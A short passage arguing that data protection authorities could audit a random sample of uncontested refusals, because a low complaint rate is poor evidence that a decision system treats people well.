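People who will not appeal need somebody else to look for mistakes. Data protection authorities can require companies to hand over information needed for the authorities' work, so they could check a random sample of uncontested refusals. If these turned out to be wrong about as often as contested ones, a low number of complaints would be poor evidence that a system treats people well. Regulators would then have good reason to order companies to review old refusals, including uncontested ones.
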